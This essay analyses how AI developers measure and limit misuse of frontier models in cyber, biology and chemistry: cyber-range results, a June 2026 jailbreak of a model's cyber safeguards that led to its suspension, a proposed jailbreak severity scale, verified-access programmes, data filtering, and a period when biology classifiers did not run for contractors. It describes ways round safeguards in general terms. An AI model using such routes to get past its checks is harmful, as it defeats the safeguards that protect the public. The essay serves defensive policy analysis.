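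A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which the model has to work its way through an imitation of a company's network. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, up from 53% for the previous coding model. A scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 81% of the time. Requiring only one success is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but a real company might detect the first few attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges mostly lack the monitoring and clutter of a real network.

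Results also vary between tests of supposedly similar skills. When the security company Irregular tested the same model on multi-stage attack scenarios that required making decisions and recovering from setbacks, the model solved none of them. In AISI's range, models tested up to October 2025 reached the easiest of the first three flags increasingly often, but rarely reached the other two. On shorter tasks suited to an apprentice, the best models' average success rate had risen from below 9% in late 2023 to 50%.

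By September 2026 some of these tests had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws that developers also use to test their safeguards. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra did much better on the new set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for cyber.

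Anthropic describes its Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, wrote almost twice as many working exploits as Opus 5 in Anthropic's Firefox test. Such comparisons are the great advantage of cyber tests for measuring uplift, because a developer can run a weaker, widely available model on the same task and see directly what the stronger one adds.

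But these tests mostly measure what a model does alone, which can differ from how much it helps a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so in biology a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a novice. This is less of a concern in cyber, where an agent can carry out the work itself and a novice may only need to state a goal.

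A model's score when it is tested alone may also understate how much it could help an expert. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in two cyber ranges, it solved neither, even with a rough plan, but solved both when testers gave it part of the solution in code. A skilled attacker could supply such code too.

Saebo and colleagues came closer to measuring help when they showed that a proof of concept let a model complete many more difficult exploits, although the help went to a model rather than a person. The cyber equivalent of the biology trials would randomly assign people to attack the same test systems with or without a model. None of the cyber results above comes from such a trial, which would be quicker than the laboratory trial because software could score it and no cells would need to grow.

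### What the chemistry scores show

The main public figures for chemistry are test scores. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best models were about 60% above the experts' score in biology, and AISI said chemistry was quickly catching up.

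Experts scored 38% in chemistry and 44% in biology on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Every frontier model AISI tested now scores higher. The best models beat the experts' score by almost 90%, but AISI gives that figure with the biology baseline, so it may not hold for chemistry.

These scores measure knowledge, and none of the human trials described above covered chemical weapons. The closest is OpenAI's quiz on abrin, a toxin that, like a chemical agent, does not reproduce. A developer basing a chemistry threshold on these trials would have to extrapolate from biology.

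The laboratory trial shows why that is risky. Models seemed to help with growing cells but gave poor advice on assembling DNA, even though both tasks were in the same field. Their help with purifying a chemical could be better or worse than their help with either task. A trial of chemical purification would be practical, since participants could make a harmless compound of similar difficulty and instruments could measure its purity.

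### The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 a disagreement over uplift took one of the most capable AI models off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

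According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, US officials also heard of bypasses by several other companies. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

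Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, exposing routine defensive work but none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

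The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

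Anthropic's finding is persuasive about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because anyone with access to the report and the other models could repeat the test. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers might have used the same prompts on a harder target and obtained something no other model could provide. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it has an interest in that conclusion and has not published the tests in enough detail for outsiders to check.

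CNAS describes the information as apparently useful for cyberattacks. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because information that helps an attacker still gives no uplift if other models also provide it. If that account is right, blocking the answers in Amazon's report prevented almost no harm, while everyone lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and programmers then had more false alarms. But the government had to act before Anthropic had finished its tests, and the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was.

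### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded by drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
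- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

Capability gain is scored first because a zero ends the assessment and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it works on every target and anyone can find it online. The top score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the output mixes good and bad results, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell them apart.

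On this scale, the jailbreak in the earlier Log4Shell example would have scored highly in December 2021 but scores CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. So a developer might have to rescore old jailbreaks whenever a competitor releases a better model.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June bypass would probably have rated CJS-0 or close to it. With a shared scale, both sides would have been asking what other models could do, and Anthropic could have started answering that question on the first day. The scale alone would not have ended the dispute, because officials could still have questioned the tests.

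For other jailbreaks, the scale adds up the four scores, which could produce odd rankings. Suppose all the axes run from 0 to 4. A widely known trick that helps attackers slightly with many tasks might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 13. A secret technique that finds unknown flaws in banking software might score 4, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 7, although most people would worry about it more. Anthropic deals with this by letting reviewers raise, but never lower, the final level, for instance when a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

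Other companies have taken up the idea. OpenAI said in September that it was working with partners on a common rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed one in November. The proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of use. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

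### Could a similar scale work for biology?

Two of the axes would carry over to biology easily. Discoverability doesn't depend on the subject, and breadth would matter even more because a novice needs help with many steps. Ease of weaponisation would need a new definition, because much of the work of turning a jailbreak into an attack happens on a computer in cyber, while in biology most of it happens in a laboratory and depends little on skill with AI.

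Capability gain is the hardest to transfer from cyber to biology. After the June bypass, Anthropic could give the same code to other models and see whether they found the same flaws. A biology team could also compare other models' answers to the same question, but that would show only whether the information was new, not whether it would bring someone closer to a weapon. Testing the latter directly would be unethical, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Even with substitutes, Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and appeared about six months later, which is far too slow for a company deciding this week whether to suspend a model.

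The biology trials compare people who have AI models with people who have none, whereas the severity scale counts other companies' models among an attacker's existing tools. An attacker in late 2026 can download a capable open-weight model, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 might add little even if AI in general adds a lot. A trial would have to give its control group the best freely available model to measure a jailbreak's capability gain in biology.

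That baseline is right for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, but it can mislead companies deciding how strong their safeguards should be. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without biology safeguards. Each can truthfully say that its model gives an attacker nothing the other four don't, although the five together may help attackers a great deal. If all five relied on that argument, none would add safeguards. The same could happen in cyber, but mistakes there are often easier to correct, because defenders can patch a flaw once they know about it.

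A workable biology scale would probably have experts compare the jailbroken model's answers with published sources and those of other available models. They would score how specific and correct the new information was, and whether it helped with a step where attackers usually fail. The scale would also need a different rule for zero than cyber, where a team can justify a zero by showing that another model does the same thing, because a biology jailbreak may look harmless only because nobody has tested it well. OpenAI faced the same problem with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Following that precedent, a biology scale could give a zero only when the same information is demonstrably available elsewhere, and a provisional middle score when the evidence is unclear.

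## What verified access and other layers add

Developers have added other safeguards to compensate for what the classifier can't determine from a request. Verified access relaxes the classifier's restrictions for vetted users. Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model is trained on it, so the model learns less that the classifier has to block.

### Access programmes for security work

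OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Security teams that needed even more permissive models could express interest in a smaller, invitation-only programme. OpenAI forbids trusted users to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

OpenAI planned to offer advanced cyber work with GPT-6 Astra first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In September, it published exploit-writing results for Astra that it had measured with Daybreak Blue access, so they show what vetted defenders can get, which is more than the public version offers.

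Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work instead of making it generally available, according to the model's system card. *Behold Mythos!* dates this to early April 2026. The programme, Project Glasswing, later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In June, Anthropic used it to distribute Mythos 5, in collaboration with the US government.

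Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which offered a single level of looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 it split the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
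| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members are moving to the top tier, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review all other applicants for that tier.

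The lowest tier is odd because Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 treat incident response and malware analysis as benign, so nobody should need to prove their identity to get help with either. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may still interrupt malware analysis, so Defense Access partly makes up for false alarms.

Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, even in the top tier. The classifier still runs for approved users, with a different boundary between allowed and blocked requests, and Anthropic warns them to expect some mistaken blocks.

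Much of what a verified user gains comes from the looser safeguards rather than the stronger model. On CyScenarioBench, a cyber test, Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 67.6% for the cheaper Opus 5.5 with no safeguards. In protein design, the two models scored 85.1% and 82.6%.

### Access for biologists, and the gap for chemists

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its biology classifiers in May 2025. Its staff vetted them by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its systems secure. Anthropic developed a more formal version, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by August 2026 and was taking applications by November, when Mythos 5.2 came out. Members get safeguards designed for professional research and development, but only in biology. The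 cyber programme likewise does not change the biology safeguards, so a company that does both kinds of work needs both approvals.

Vetted organisations can use OpenAI's mainline models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, while a separate application covers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers GPT-Rosalind free to projects such as disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures.

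Neither company has announced an equivalent for chemists, although pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported at Fable 5's launch that the model rerouted their research questions too. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would stay limited to Opus models for the time being. The access programme it announced was for life sciences professionals, so industrial chemists have no obvious place to apply at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

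This gap exists even though developers could check some applicants. They could ask for evidence of the declarations that the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires, although these cover only part of the chemical industry.

### What a check can establish

A penetration tester's permission usually covers one client's systems for a limited time. Anthropic can verify that a testing firm exists and is competent. A firm can qualify with, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. But when the firm applies, its contract for next month's work may not exist yet, so Anthropic may be unable to check that the firm has permission for that work.

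Anthropic asks companies' own red teams and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its published list of proofs for outside testing firms doesn't include that confirmation, although these firms' permission changes most often. The firms need a second approval before they work for customers, but Anthropic grants it for each service a firm offers rather than for each client. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) required the customer to own or operate the systems. Anthropic has to rely largely on the firm to observe that limit.

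A biologist's permission lasts longer. US federal guidelines require institutions to have a biosafety committee with authority to approve projects involving recombinant or synthetic genetic material, according to University of Vermont guidance. Under UNT Dallas' *IBC Project Registration*, for example, approval can last up to three years, with annual reviews, and covers only the work in the application. An AI developer could check an approval like this once and rely on it for months.

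OpenAI comes close to doing so. It requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission and limits use to "institutionally authorized" work in the approved application. But laboratory approvals have gaps too, because a scientist who designs proteins entirely on a computer may never have needed the committee's permission. Molecular design is one of the subjects Fable blocks.

Verification changes the odds that a request is harmful, but the paperwork doesn't establish what a particular request is for in either field. A tester with a contract from one bank can use the model against another, and a virologist with an approved project can ask about a different virus.

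In the earlier example, 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and ten of them are criminals. If 80% of the honest testers and one of the criminals pass an identity check, the verified group contains 792 testers and one criminal, and the chance that a request from it is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.13%. A developer that blocks requests with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful would have refused all 1,000 people without the check, but can now help the 793 people in the verified group.

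The other group contains 198 honest testers and nine criminals, which raises the chance of harm to about 4.3%. The developer now has more reason to block the honest testers, even though their requests haven't changed. A better access programme therefore leaves honest people outside it more likely to be blocked.

### Who is left out

Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, so an independent researcher who hunts for bugs can get help confirming a flaw but not the full help with exploits that a company's red team receives. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, supply a recent document from a client and have been in business for at least a year. A new firm could therefore be rejected because of its age even if it has two good testers.

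Anthropic replies that its public models can handle everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier during the review, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. These concessions are useful, but Anthropic reports that high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target.

Organisations outside the United States face a different barrier. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations, while working with the government to add others at home and abroad. When deciding who may join the cyber programme, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the technology or forces the applicant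 to give access, so a hospital's security team could be refused because of the country it works in. Glasswing had reached more than fifteen countries before the export controls of June, so vetting foreign organisations is at least possible.

Security companies also complain that criminals face no such restrictions. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. ArmorCode has verified access, and Lambert was praising the programme for letting its staff reason about attacks as an attacker would, but a firm still waiting for approval could make the same point as a complaint.

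### Stolen and misused accounts

Because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, Anthropic makes account security a condition of entry. Members of the Defense tier must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace their API keys (the codes that let software use a model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

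Organisations attest that they have these controls, but an attestation can be wrong. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse over time. An early version of the programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded customers whose data Anthropic had agreed not to retain. Anthropic now admits some of these customers for internal work, although it has to rely more on trust because it can see less of what they do.

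Besides the risk of theft, approved employees may misuse their access. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to have ways to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access, and to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse. These requirements would help against a rogue scientist in a large laboratory, but much less if the laboratory's leaders were the attackers.

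Anthropic tries to stop approved firms from passing on their access. In what it calls a managed service, customers receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and they never prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which would require it to trust people it had never checked.

### Removing the knowledge before release

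Verification can't protect an open-weight model, because people who download it can run it without anyone's approval. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This still protects an open-weight model, at least until someone retrains it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering by removing text on dual-use biology from language models' training data. The resulting models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities did not suffer. The filtering also withstood further training meant to undo it, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

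In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out data about all CBRN weapons, including chemical ones. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing would lower its score to 35%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the model would still need a classifier.

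Filtering may be less durable in models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. In a study of open-weight protein models published in October 2026, AISI found filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on a smaller set of data). Scale AI, reporting on joint research with Princeton University and others, similarly warns that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered models and that common techniques can recover it. One possible reason is that related organisms have similar proteins, so a model can learn much about the proteins of harmful organisms from those of their harmless relatives.

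This weakness matters because of who uses these models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how biosecurity specialists originally separated the risk of chatbots making dangerous knowledge available to novices from the risk of specialised biological models letting experts do more than they could before. An expert who wants to misuse a protein model is much more likely than a novice to know how to fine-tune it.

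A developer can instead keep a biological model private and give it only to approved scientists. A companion study that AISI published the same day tested whether leading coding agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information, and what that means for access controls. Papers often explain how a tool works even when the tool is restricted. If an agent can build a working copy from that explanation, restricting the original delays an attacker only as long as the copying takes.

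Righetti and colleagues warn that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological tools. Much of that work would look like ordinary machine learning, so a classifier that first checks whether a conversation is about biology might let it through. Biological safety would then depend partly on how a company screens requests for code.

### Could filtering work for cyber?

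Filtering training data suits subjects where the dangerous knowledge is in documents that few other tasks require, as in parts of biology and chemistry. An engineer could remove papers on enhancing a particular pathogen and still have a model that explains vaccines and interprets blood tests.

In cyber, an engineer could remove published exploits and malware-writing guides from the training data. But a model that understands how programs use memory, and can debug them, has most of what it needs to work out an exploit. GPT-6 Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so there were no documents about them to remove. Filtering out everything that contributes to this skill would remove much of what makes a model good at programming and make it worse at fixing flaws.

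Filtering might still work for narrow pieces of cyber knowledge, such as the details of an unusual industrial control system, but an agent that can search the web could look up those details when it needed them. The same applies to biology and chemistry.

Filtering also undermines verified access. If Anthropic had filtered virology out of the model that Fable and Mythos share, approved virologists would have nothing to unlock, and Anthropic would have to train a second model for them. Developers who release open weights can't unlock abilities for only a few users, so they lose less by filtering.

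### Where the classifier runs

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block biological weapons misuse in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report of 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

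The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the slower checks that normally look for missed attacks had nothing to examine. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The contractors had the kind of exemption that Anthropic's access programmes grant, without the checks those programmes require.

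Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

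That is reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker in a red-teaming job would have been hidden. If one of those 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including it.

On the same platforms, a few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged this. The company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and, to its credit, contained it within 90 minutes.

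A small gap in coverage can matter more than a classifier's published accuracy. Suppose a classifier runs on 99% of traffic and catches 95% of the harmful requests it screens. If attackers are spread evenly across traffic, it catches about 94% of their requests. If half of them find and use the uncovered 1%, it catches less than half. Jailbreak bounties don't expose such gaps because the testers attack a system with its classifiers on.

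Coverage can also differ between services that sell the same model. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic limits its cyber programme there to organisations already exempt from data retention.

Anthropic says the contractor gap makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". One way to look for them is to test every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and approved customers, with requests that the classifier should block, and to repeat the test whenever someone changes a setting.
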